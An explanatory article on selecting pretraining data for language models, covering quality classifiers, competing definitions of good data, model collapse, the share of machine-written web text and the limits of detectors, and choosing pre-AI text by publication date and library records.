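# Filtering training data with trusted human-written text, and the limits of machine judges of data quality

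## What a data filter does and what "good data" can mean

Training-data filtering is the step in building a large language model where developers decide which documents the model will learn from. A language model is a program that predicts text, and it learns most of what it can do from its training documents. There are billions of these, too many for people to read first, so developers have to use a rule or a machine to choose them. They can select text that people have already vouched for, such as books that a library cataloged before a certain year or papers that other scientists cite often. They can also train a model to find similar text, or prompt a language model to rate documents directly.

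### From web pages to a training set

The first and longest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. *Dataset Design for Large Language Models*, a university lecture by Shankar, gives the example of a model that is given "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability of 0.12 to "mat" and 0.08 to "floor". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of whatever came next in the real document. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. It is about 2.1 if the next word was "mat", and it would be 0 if the model had given "mat" a probability of 1. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so learning to predict a hoax lowers it just as learning to predict a proof does. Any preference for the proof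 has to come from the choice of documents.

Language models predict tokens, which are short runs of characters that may be whole words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English, though the ratio can differ in other languages.

Developers select training documents from an unfiltered collection called the pool. Most open pools come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its software collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks that month, and only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. The rest had been collected before, so a pool that combines many crawls contains a lot of repeated text.

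DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a public testbed for comparing ways of choosing training data, has a pool of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, about as many documents as ninety crawls the size of August's. The filtered version, *DCLM-baseline*, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. The description the DCLM Team published with it rounds this to 4 trillion tokens in 3 billion documents and lists three filtering steps. The first step applies simple rules. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) collects typical ones, such as dropping any page that has fewer than five sentences, or more than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. The second step removes duplicates. The third uses a quality classifier, a small model that takes little compute to run, to score each remaining document.

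The rules and duplicate removal discard roughly five-sixths of the pool before DCLM's classifier runs. The classifier then keeps the top 10% of what remains, leaving 1.6% of the original pool.

A classifier learns what to look for from a reference set, a small collection of documents that developers assume to be good. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that learns to tell documents in the reference set from documents in the pool. The classifier then gives each pool document a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the reference set. The reference set is usually too small to train a large model on. One reference set in the paper, built from questions and answers on a Reddit forum, has 325,000 documents.

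Albalak and colleagues divide data selection into a utility function, which gives each document a score, and a selection mechanism, which uses the score to decide whether to keep the document. The most common mechanism is to keep documents that score above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold as a fixed score, such as 0.9, or as a share of the pool, such as the top 10%. A fixed score keeps more of a good crawl and might keep nothing from a terrible one, while a top-10% rule keeps a tenth of any crawl, even if all of it is junk. Some developers also keep a few low-scoring documents at random, on the grounds that no reference set contains every kind of text worth having.

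### Five properties under one word

What the score should measure is much less settled than how the filter works. Albalak and colleagues say that "high-quality" is not a well-defined term for pretraining data. They narrow it to text that people are known to have written and have probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out that influential papers refer to high-quality text and give Wikipedia as an example, but never define the term. They argue that any choice of examples implies a value judgment, and they compare such choices with three other measures of writing that nobody would expect to agree with one another: factuality ratings for news outlets, grades for student essays, and literary prizes.

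"Good" data can mean at least five things: that a person wrote the text, that it is true, that it is well written, that it is harmless, and that a model learns something useful from it. A text can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, a medical textbook from 1910 could be written by a physician, and written well, but recommend treating syphilis with mercury, which is toxic.

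A person certainly wrote any text that dates from 1910, because no machine then could have produced a page of it. That certainty comes entirely from the date, because authorship is a fact about a document's history, and a language model could in principle have produced the same words last week.

The book is probably still right about the bones, but its chapter on syphilis is wrong. Its editors would have approved both, since mercury was the standard treatment at the time. Careful editing therefore guarantees at most that a text matches what its editors believed. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for scoring educational web pages, argues that a learner who absorbs an error from teaching material ends up with a misconception, which is worse than a gap in knowledge and can resist later correction.

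Good writing is also separate from accuracy. Garrod and colleagues note that a passage can be "accurate but impenetrable, or engaging but wrong", and the textbook's chapter on syphilis is the second kind. They therefore have each criterion judged without regard to the others. For some features, such as how much prior knowledge a text demands, they treat neither a high nor a low level as better, because a page that suits a medical student is useless to a ten-year-old, and vice versa.

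Developers who filter for harmlessness mostly mean the absence of abuse, slurs and private information, but the word can also mean that a text doesn't lead to anyone being hurt. The textbook easily passes the developers' test, yet a patient who followed it could be poisoned. A court judgment that describes an assault in explicit detail may be flagged by every filter without hurting anyone.

Usefulness for training is the odd one out, because it is not a property of a document at all. Albalak and colleagues start from the view that the best training set is the one that most closely matches the text on which developers will test the model. By that standard the textbook is valuable for a model that will answer questions about the history of medicine and a liability for one that will advise patients. Nait Saada and colleagues offer a definition with no particular task in it, which they call data-conditioning.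 Take two datasets, "clean" and "dirty", and train one model on $n$ examples from each. The clean set is better conditioned if

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^{n}_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta^{n}_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}}),$$

where $\theta^{n}$ is the trained model and $\mathcal{L}$ its average loss on the dirty set. In words, the model that studied clean text predicts dirty text at least as well as the model that studied dirty text. This ought to look strange. A perfect learner with plenty of data would always do best by practicing on the same kind of material it will face, and the definition has content only because real training is imperfect and some data make it easier. The definition also holds only relative to a training method and a number of examples. Truth, authorship and harm appear nowhere in it.

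In practice, developers often combine these five properties. In *Data Darwinism Part II*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models write and improve the instructions for cleaning web text. The prompt for the model that inspects samples defines good pretraining data as natural (meaning authentic human language), informative, accurate, clean and safe. *FIRE* (2025) describes a check in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered yes-or-no questions about selected texts. Four questions covered style, facts, educational value and required expertise separately, and a fifth combined formatting, usable knowledge and the absence of harmful content. *Meta-rater* (2025) rates professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness separately. The table shows which of the five properties each set of criteria touches on.

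| Criteria | A person wrote it | True | Well written | Harmless | Useful for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albalak and colleagues, working definition | human-written | – | probably edited | – | – |
| Mi and colleagues, prompt | natural | accurate | clean | safe | informative |
| *FIRE*, combined question | – | usable knowledge | well formatted | nothing harmful | informative signal |
| *Meta-rater*, four ratings | – | – | readability, cleanliness | – | – |
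| Garrod and colleagues, core criteria | – | factual accuracy | structure, engagement | – | – |

Some of these placements are loose ("usable knowledge" is at best related to truth), and professionalism and reasoning fit none of the columns well. The gaps still matter, because a document could get top marks on all four *Meta-rater* scales even if it were entirely false or machine-generated.

The properties can also conflict. In one example from Mi and colleagues, a travel-health page ended with a line of French press-registration boilerplate. Their cleaning model removed the boilerplate, as intended, but it also rewrote the author's chatty warning about bare feet and fresh water as a single neutral sentence, which left the page cleaner but slightly less human-written.

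### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A judge that looks for any one of these properties can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report that a document has the property when it does not, and a false negative is a failure to report the property when the document has it. If the judge looks for good documents, a false positive lets junk into the training set and a false negative throws away something worth keeping. If it looks for bad documents, the effects are reversed. Some developers have deleted every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities, and Albalak and colleagues cite a warning that such lists often produce false positives among legal and medical texts.

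An error rate therefore means little until one knows which property the filter is supposed to select for. Keeping the 1910 textbook is a false positive if the filter is meant to select sound medical advice, but not if it is meant to select good prose.

How much damage the errors do depends on the base rate, the share of the pool that has the property before any filtering. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1% of a million documents are good, and that a judge recognizes 90% of the good ones while wrongly passing 5% of the rest. It keeps 9,000 good documents and 49,500 bad ones, so about 85% of the "filtered" set is bad. Give the same judge a pool in which 30% of documents are good, and it keeps 270,000 good documents and 35,000 bad ones, so that only about 11% of the result is bad. The judge has not changed at all. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $h$ the share of good documents that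 the judge recognizes and $f$ the share of bad ones that it wrongly passes, the good share of what it keeps is

$$\frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}.$$

When good documents are rare, $f$ matters most, and even a low false-positive rate can let through many bad documents. If nearly all of DCLM's 200 billion documents were bad, a rate of 1% would let through almost 2 billion of them, and the whole filtered set has only 3 billion documents. A developer also cannot look up the base rate. Estimating what share of the web is true, or human-written, requires a judge that the developer already trusts, at least on a sample.

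### Who or what does the judging

Three kinds of judge are available, and they have access to different evidence.

When people publish, catalog, cite, link to or vote for a text, they leave records. Together with the date and channel of publication, these records make up the document's provenance, and they are easy to check. The date on the textbook's title page shows who could have written it, but not whether its claims about mercury are correct. Citations and votes show that somebody reacted to a text, but not why. According to Gururangan and colleagues, OpenAI used votes to select training data for GPT-2, one of its early models, by collecting web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

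Trained models read the text itself. They include the small quality classifiers described above and LLM judges, which are large language models that developers prompt to rate documents against written criteria. LLM judges are too expensive to run on a whole pool, so developers often have one rate a sample and then train a smaller model to copy its ratings. *Meta-rater* used a large model to rate 500,000 documents for this purpose. A model that sees only the text has to use patterns from its training to guess at everything outside the text, including who wrote the page and whether mercury cures any disease.

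Human readers can check what a text says. A physician would spot the mercury within minutes and could say which other chapters are still sound. But no staff that a developer could hire could read a pool of 240 trillion tokens, so people check samples or write the examples from which a model learns.

None of the three directly measures how useful the data is for training. To measure that, developers have to train a model on the selected data and test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Mi and colleagues estimate that testing each candidate cleaning method this way takes thousands of hours of processor time. They instead had a language model grade samples of the cleaned text from 1 to 10.

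## Machine-written text on the web and the limits of detecting it

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people had written nearly all the prose in Common Crawl, so developers building training sets could take human authorship for granted, unlike other properties of good data. A recent crawl contains a great deal of text from earlier language models, so a developer who trains on it is partly training a new model to imitate old ones.

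Imitation of this kind leaves traces in a model's writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked strong models to name the company whose model had written a given text. The three best each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which would explain the resemblance. However, such training would expose a model to much more machine-written text than a web crawl does, and a borrowed style is not necessarily harmful. The more serious fear is that repeatedly training models on other models' output destroys information.

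### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It starts when a model's output omits rare information by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 new documents, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

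A topic that appears in ten documents out of 1,000 is much less likely to vanish, with a chance of about 1 in 23,000 in a single round. But its count also drifts. Ten documents may become seven, and the next model then learns the lower frequency. Nothing pulls the count back toward ten, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast this happens in simple cases. The time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original text. For a bell curve that each generation re-estimates from $n$ samples, the spread shrinks to almost nothing on a timescale of about $n$ rounds. The reason is that the standard estimate of a variance comes out slightly too low, by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ on average, and the errors multiply:

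$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 samples per round, a little over a third of the variance is left after 100 rounds. With a billion samples, nobody would notice the loss for a very long time. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow, at least in distributions this simple.

Damage appeared much sooner in the experiment that made the idea famous. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small pretrained model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had it write continuations for the whole collection, 64 tokens at a time, and trained the next generation on the result. When they kept none of the original text, the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28. (Perplexity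 is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. But when they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

That last result already contains the main rebuttal. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the old data in each round, as most earlier experiments had done, with adding the new data to the old. Replacement led toward collapse, while accumulation avoided it across a range of model sizes and architectures. The paper also analyzed a chain of simple linear models, which shows why. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of noise to the squared error, so the error keeps growing. Under accumulation,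 the data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total, so their noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

Other theoretical results also show that the outcome depends on the mixture. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, showed for a statistical model of language that collapse is unavoidable when training on machine text alone, but that a mixture can avoid it if the amount of machine text stays below some maximum. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat repeated training as a random walk in which larger samples mean smaller steps. If round $t$ uses $n_t$ samples and adds an error proportional to $1/n_t$, the total error grows without limit when the sample size is constant. The same happens when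 the sample size grows in proportion to $t$, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no upper limit. The sample size has to grow faster than that to prevent collapse, as Xu and colleagues proved for unbiased estimates.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to real pretraining. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later analyses such as Schaeffer and colleagues' position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be weaker under realistic conditions. Developers keep their old crawls, so their situation looks more like accumulating data than replacing it. But those crawls contain nothing people have written since 2022, so developers have to use the mixed web for newer human text, including new laws, discoveries and turns of phrase.

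On the web, the evidence for a loss of variety is stronger than the evidence for a loss of accuracy. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that websites their detector classified as AI-written or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the rest were. They also had people check factual claims from monthly samples of websites, and found no significant link between the share of AI text and the rate of false claims. That test compared only 33 months, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

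*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes detection as a remedy for model collapse. Whether that is practical depends on how much machine-written text there is and how well detectors can identify it.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The most careful estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and ran one or two detectors on each page, depending on its language. They measured how often the detectors flag human text using the 30 snapshots from before 2022, in which nearly every flag must be a mistake, and how often the detectors miss machine text using test collections of known origin. They then used a statistical model to correct the raw counts for both kinds of error. They estimate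 that language models had written or edited about 24% of pages in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%), and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

The share varied widely across pages and sites. It was 33% on pages entirely in English but 17% on pages with no English, and 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was 27.5% on sites that few well-connected sites link to, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites.

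Other studies report quite different numbers. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 random English pages from the July 2026 crawl and found signs of AI authorship on 10%. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's description of its method. Dolezal and colleagues sampled English-language sites that the Internet Archive had captured for the first time, and put the share at about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, looked only at articles and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. Its study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, found that about half of new English articles were primarily AI-written in early 2026, a share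 that had barely changed in a year.

| Study | What it counts | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | all pages with enough text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | same | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | same | 35% |
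| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite | new English articles, early 2026 | average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 50% |

Most of the spread comes from what each study counts. A crawl collects many old pages, so machine-written text makes up a smaller share of the whole web than of new pages. Articles are also attractive to automate. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol, the European police agency, forecast in a 2022 report that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. All the studies' figures are far below that forecast.

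The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, because both numbers come from the same archive, a month apart, and mainly from the same detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and such rules excluded about 42% of the archive. If none of the short pages had been flagged, Pew's 10% of all pages would be about 17% of the longer ones. The detector also caught only about 73% of machine text in suitable English test collections, and dividing 17% by 0.73 gives roughly 24%. The rest of the gap may come from how each team ran the detector. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 in Visokay and colleagues' setup but only about 1% in Pew's, so Pew's setup probably also missed more machine text.

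### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model tends to write tokens to which it gives a high probability, and a second language model can usually predict those tokens well too. The simplest detector averages the log probability of each token under a scoring model and flags any text above a cutoff. However, formulaic human prose is also predictable, and machine-written text on an obscure subject may not be. Binoculars, a widely used detector, therefore computes a ratio. The numerator measures how badly one model predicts the text's actual tokens, and the denominator measures how badly it predicts the tokens that a closely related model would be likely to produce in the same places. Binoculars flags text with a low ratio because it is hardly more surprising than machine-generated tokens would be.

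Like quality classifiers, trained detectors learn from examples, in this case of human and machine-written text. Pangram, a company that sells such detectors, also publishes a smaller open version, Open Pangram. If the machine texts in the training set are shorter than the human ones, or cover different subjects, a classifier may learn to detect length or subject instead of authorship. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) built a training corpus by having 38 language models write counterparts to human texts on the same subjects and at similar lengths. A separate part of the corpus has 27,700 texts that mix human and machine writing, with labels marking the machine-written stretches character by character.

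A general-purpose model can also detect machine-written text if asked, though until recently this worked poorly. In Desai and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified both who wrote the prose and where the ideas came from for 27% of documents, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 91%.

Watermarks work differently, because the company that runs the generating model has to add them. In the best-known scheme, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the previous token determines a pseudorandom split of the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, and the generator slightly favors green tokens. Anyone with the key can then count them. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and a text has $g$ green tokens out of $T$, the test statistic is

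$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With half the vocabulary green, 130 green tokens out of 200 give $z = 4.2$, which ordinary writing would reach by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. But watermark detection cannot identify text from a generator that doesn't add a watermark, and Dolezal and colleagues describe text watermarks as easy to circumvent. None of the web estimates above uses watermarks.

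### Error rates

The best detectors are now very good at classifying clean text that is entirely human-written or entirely machine-written. Desai and colleagues tested them on about 36,000 documents from public collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts known to be human-written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but the Gemini result does not depend on Pangram's product.

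These detectors are too expensive to run on a whole pool. Desai and colleagues put the price per 1,000 documents at $376 for Pangram 4.1 and $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed about as well. Even at $27, scoring DCLM's 200 billion documents would cost $5.4 billion. A developer would have to use a much smaller detector, and the small ones are considerably worse. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cutoff to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. It then flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them more than the prose did. On non-English test texts, it caught only 36% of machine writing.

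AI text is harder to detect after it has been through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewords it to get past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detectors it tested missed more than 96% of AI-rewritten academic abstracts once a humanizer had reworded them. AI rewrites can be hard to detect even without a humanizer. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared human-written US federal texts with AI-styled rewrites of the same content, and scored five detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one (guessing gives 0.5). Four of the five, including Binoculars, scored 0.8 or lower.

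There is a theoretical limit behind this. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that even the best possible detector satisfies

$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + d - \tfrac{d^2}{2},$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between human and machine text, a number that is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. At $d = 0.5$ the limit is 0.875, and at $d = 0.1$ it is about 0.6. The theorem does not say how large $d$ is. The recent success of detectors on ordinary AI text shows that $d$ is still large there, so the prediction that better models would soon become undetectable has not come true so far. For text that someone has deliberately disguised, it is much closer to the truth.

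When a person and a language model have both contributed to a text, it is unclear whether a detector should flag it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that a language model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Those flags are correct for a developer who wants untouched human prose, but mistaken for one who cares about where the ideas came from. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 94% of texts that people had written together with a language model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), who built that collection of texts, conclude in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that no detector is consistently best across datasets and definitions of AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays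 from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when mixed and low-confidence verdicts were counted as AI.

Detectors falsely flag some writers more often than others. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, using texts from before ChatGPT to measure false positives. Binoculars flagged almost none of these texts, RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 88%, and one simple predictability score flagged all of them. Editing by a native speaker lowered the false-positive rate of one classifier, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses predictability, from 25% to 32%. Each manuscript's author and content stayed the same, so these detectors were responding partly to style. The study did not test commercial products such as Pangram and GPTZero.

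AI-written technical text is also hard to detect because there are a limited number of ways to phrase a proof. *SnapJudge* (2026) set detectors to flag only one human-written passage in 1,000. At that setting, Pangram's open EditLens model caught about a quarter of AI-written scientific prose and did poorly on proofs.

### What a detector leaves behind

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 40% of them machine-written, and deletes whatever a detector flags. If the detector catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, 20 million machine documents and 594 million human ones remain, so the filtered set is 3.3% machine-written. If the detector catches only 60% of machine text, 160 million machine documents remain and make up 21% of the set. In tests on English, Open Pangram caught 73% of machine text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human text. At those rates, about 16% of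 the filtered set would be machine-written.

Here, the purity of the filtered set depends almost entirely on the catch rate. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 4.5% hardly changes the purity, but it deletes 27 million human documents instead of 6 million. If the detector resembles some of those that Park and colleagues tested, a disproportionate number of the deleted documents will come from people writing in a second language.

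The catch rate is also the number that developers know least about. They can measure false positives on pages that predate language models, where every flag is wrong. But they have no comparable supply of web pages known to be machine-written, so they have to measure misses on test collections and hope that the web is similar. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data alone whether the catch rate or the amount of machine text has changed.

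This matters because the usual estimate of the machine-written share, $m$, comes from the same detector. If a detector with catch rate $c$ and false-positive rate $f$ flags a share $q$ of the pool, the standard correction is

$$m = \frac{q - f}{c - f}.$$

Suppose the owner of the detector that catches 60% of machine-written text believes it catches 95%. The detector flags 24.6% of the billion documents, so the owner calculates that 25% of the pool is machine-written and that filtering will leave under 2%. The true figures are 40% and 21%. The machine-written text that the detector misses stays in the pool and is also left out of the owner's estimate.

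Using several detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Pew found that Open Pangram and a commercial Pangram model agreed on 96% of pages. But Visokay and colleagues found that the open model and a commercial one tend to miss the same texts, and therefore did not count the commercial one as independent evidence. Their second detector, Binoculars, added little because it was barely better than chance on web pages, by their model's estimate. All four studies of the web rely at least partly on Pangram's detectors, so all four could overlook any kind of machine text that those detectors systematically miss. A reliable publication date before 2022 is evidence of human authorship that does not depend on a detector.

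## Choosing text by publication date and library record

Libraries recorded who published a book, and when, long before language models existed. A developer who uses those records to select old text does not need a detector for machine-written text, but depends on the catalog being right and can only use what people printed and libraries kept.

### From catalog record to training text

In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they built a public dataset of 983,004 public-domain volumes and 242 billion tokens from the Harvard Library books that Google has been scanning since 2006.

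The first step is to find each volume's date. Harvard's records have two date fields and a code for the kind of date they hold. The team used the first field if it was valid and otherwise the second. They rejected dates with unknown digits, such as "18uu", and all dates for periodicals, because those usually give the years a journal ran, not the year of a particular volume. Only 68% of the 1,075,899 volumes in Google's list had a usable date, so a developer who requires one loses about a third of this library. Of the dated volumes, 89% came from 1820 to 1920.

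The record can also be used to select texts by publisher and edition. Texts from a single official publisher are much easier to date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) contrasts its own mixed Polish sources with a Turkish corpus that other researchers built from the state gazette and parliamentary records, whose dates they could trust. The edition matters because a reprint can have a modern introduction, footnotes or spelling.

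Cargnelutti and colleagues then obtained the text by requesting each volume from Google by its library barcode. This took at least 15 days for the whole collection, and they never received about 71,000 of the listed volumes. Google had already run optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into characters. Google's own quality score averaged 88 out of 100 for these books, with a standard deviation of 12. Prose usually came out readable, but tables often became loose strings of words and numbers.

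Scanning errors can be much worse than such an average suggests. Kocur corrected a sample of his Polish corpus, mostly periodicals, by hand. In the legible text, 0.68% of characters were wrong, but 45% of the sampled passages were beyond correction. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, compared models trained on conventional OCR text with models trained on human transcriptions of the same pre-1931 works. For the same amount of computing, training on the OCR text gave 30% of the performance of training on the transcriptions. Simple pattern-based cleaning of the OCR text raised this to 70%.

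A later report on the Harvard collection, *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026), describes more thorough cleaning. The team gave every page a 128-bit fingerprint, computed so that similar pages get similar fingerprints, and treated pages within a book as duplicates when their fingerprints differed by at most 6 bits. They removed nearly 2 million pages this way, mostly repeated scans, and one memoir shrank from 692 pages to 132. They then rejoined words that printers had split at the ends of lines, and deleted running headers and page numbers. Their rule for page numbers deleted short numeric lines near the top or bottom of a page, so in a book of multiplication tables it mistook parts of the tables for page numbers and removed an average of 8.7 lines per page.

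Duplicates across books are harder to handle. About 8% of English paragraphs had a near-copy elsewhere in the collection, often because of reprints and anthologies. Lowry-Duda and colleagues labeled these paragraphs but kept them, since deleting them would leave gaps in the books. The exception was a library notice about overdue fines, of which they removed about 40,000 copies. The cleaned collection has 217 billion tokens.

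The resulting text is not representative of human writing. English makes up 44% of the tokens in the original release, German 17% and French 14%. The remaining quarter is spread over more than 370 languages. Seventeen languages, including English, German and French, have over a billion tokens each.

### What a cutoff guarantees

If a book is correctly dated to before language models existed, and the file contains only the printed text, then no language model wrote any of it. But dates can be wrong, and files can contain later additions.

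Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from the Harvard books. When they asked when Czechoslovakia was founded, the model gave the year as 1918, five years after its training text was meant to end. The likely source was *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Their filter had used the main date in each record, which for a series can be the year of the first volume, so later volumes could get through. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of a congressional journal that started in 1789. Cargnelutti and colleagues had excluded periodicals from their date analysis for this reason.

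Kocur found other gaps when he checked his Polish corpus, which is meant to end in 1918. Thirteen documents came from an Internet Archive lending collection of modern editions still in copyright, and the date field had not identified any of them as modern. Another source, a library of literary classics, files works by literary period, which does not show when a translation was made or when an author's late works were written. As a result, eleven volumes of Proust got through in a translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that post-1918 text from this library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus.

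A developer can check a date against the text itself, but this requires knowing the period well. Kocur searched for words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", which reliably indicate a later text, unlike "Stalin", which was also a surname in the Polish press of 1914. Mentions of later years are also poor evidence. A 1908 loan ran until 1968, and an encyclopedia's "1989" was a misread 1289. Kocur therefore excluded a document for mentioning later years only if it also used modern spelling. With two such years, at least 80% of the word forms he checked had to be modern, and with three or more, 20% was enough.

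Even when the date is correct, the file may contain newer material, such as library stamps, catalog numbers, and notices from scanning services. Transcription is a more awkward problem, because modern vision-language models read old pages more accurately than conventional OCR, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. A developer who uses one to clean up a book from 1890 may end up with text dated 1890 that a language model partly wrote in 2026.

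A correct date establishes only that a person wrote the text, so the 1910 medical textbook passes any later cutoff. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the Harvard books contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. Library selection also has its own biases. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ahmad's argument that models trained on archives inherit inequalities in what documents survived, what languages dominated and what institutions chose to digitize.

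### 2015 or 2022

The crawl date is usually the most reliable date for web text. A site owner can put any publication date on a page, but a copy captured in 2015 cannot contain text written later. Because Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, a developer can choose almost any cutoff since the archive began. November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, is an obvious choice, though a more cautious developer might stop at the end of 2015.

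Machines were already producing web text by 2015. Website owners used "spinning" software, which swaps words for synonyms so that search engines treat a copied article as new. Templates turned databases into pages about hotels, weather and share prices, and the Associated Press had been automating company earnings reports since 2014. Google Translate had been available since 2006. Neither cutoff excludes any of this text, although much of it is clumsy enough for simple rules to filter out.

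Machine translation and text generation both improved between the cutoffs. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in late 2016, which made its output much more fluent. A machine-translated page from 2020 is therefore harder to recognize than one from 2014, although a person usually wrote the original. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in 2020, and companies built marketing tools on such models before ChatGPT existed. A 2022 cutoff lets in some text generated by these models, though it was probably a tiny share of the web because the tools had few users by later standards.

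The earlier cutoff excludes seven years of knowledge. A model trained only on text from before 2016 would have no information about Covid-19, Britain's vote to leave the European Union, or the first detection of gravitational waves, which physicists announced in February 2016. It would also lack the programming libraries, court decisions and scientific papers of those years. Kocur cites earlier research in which models got worse at predicting text written after their training period, and making the models larger did not by itself fix the problem.

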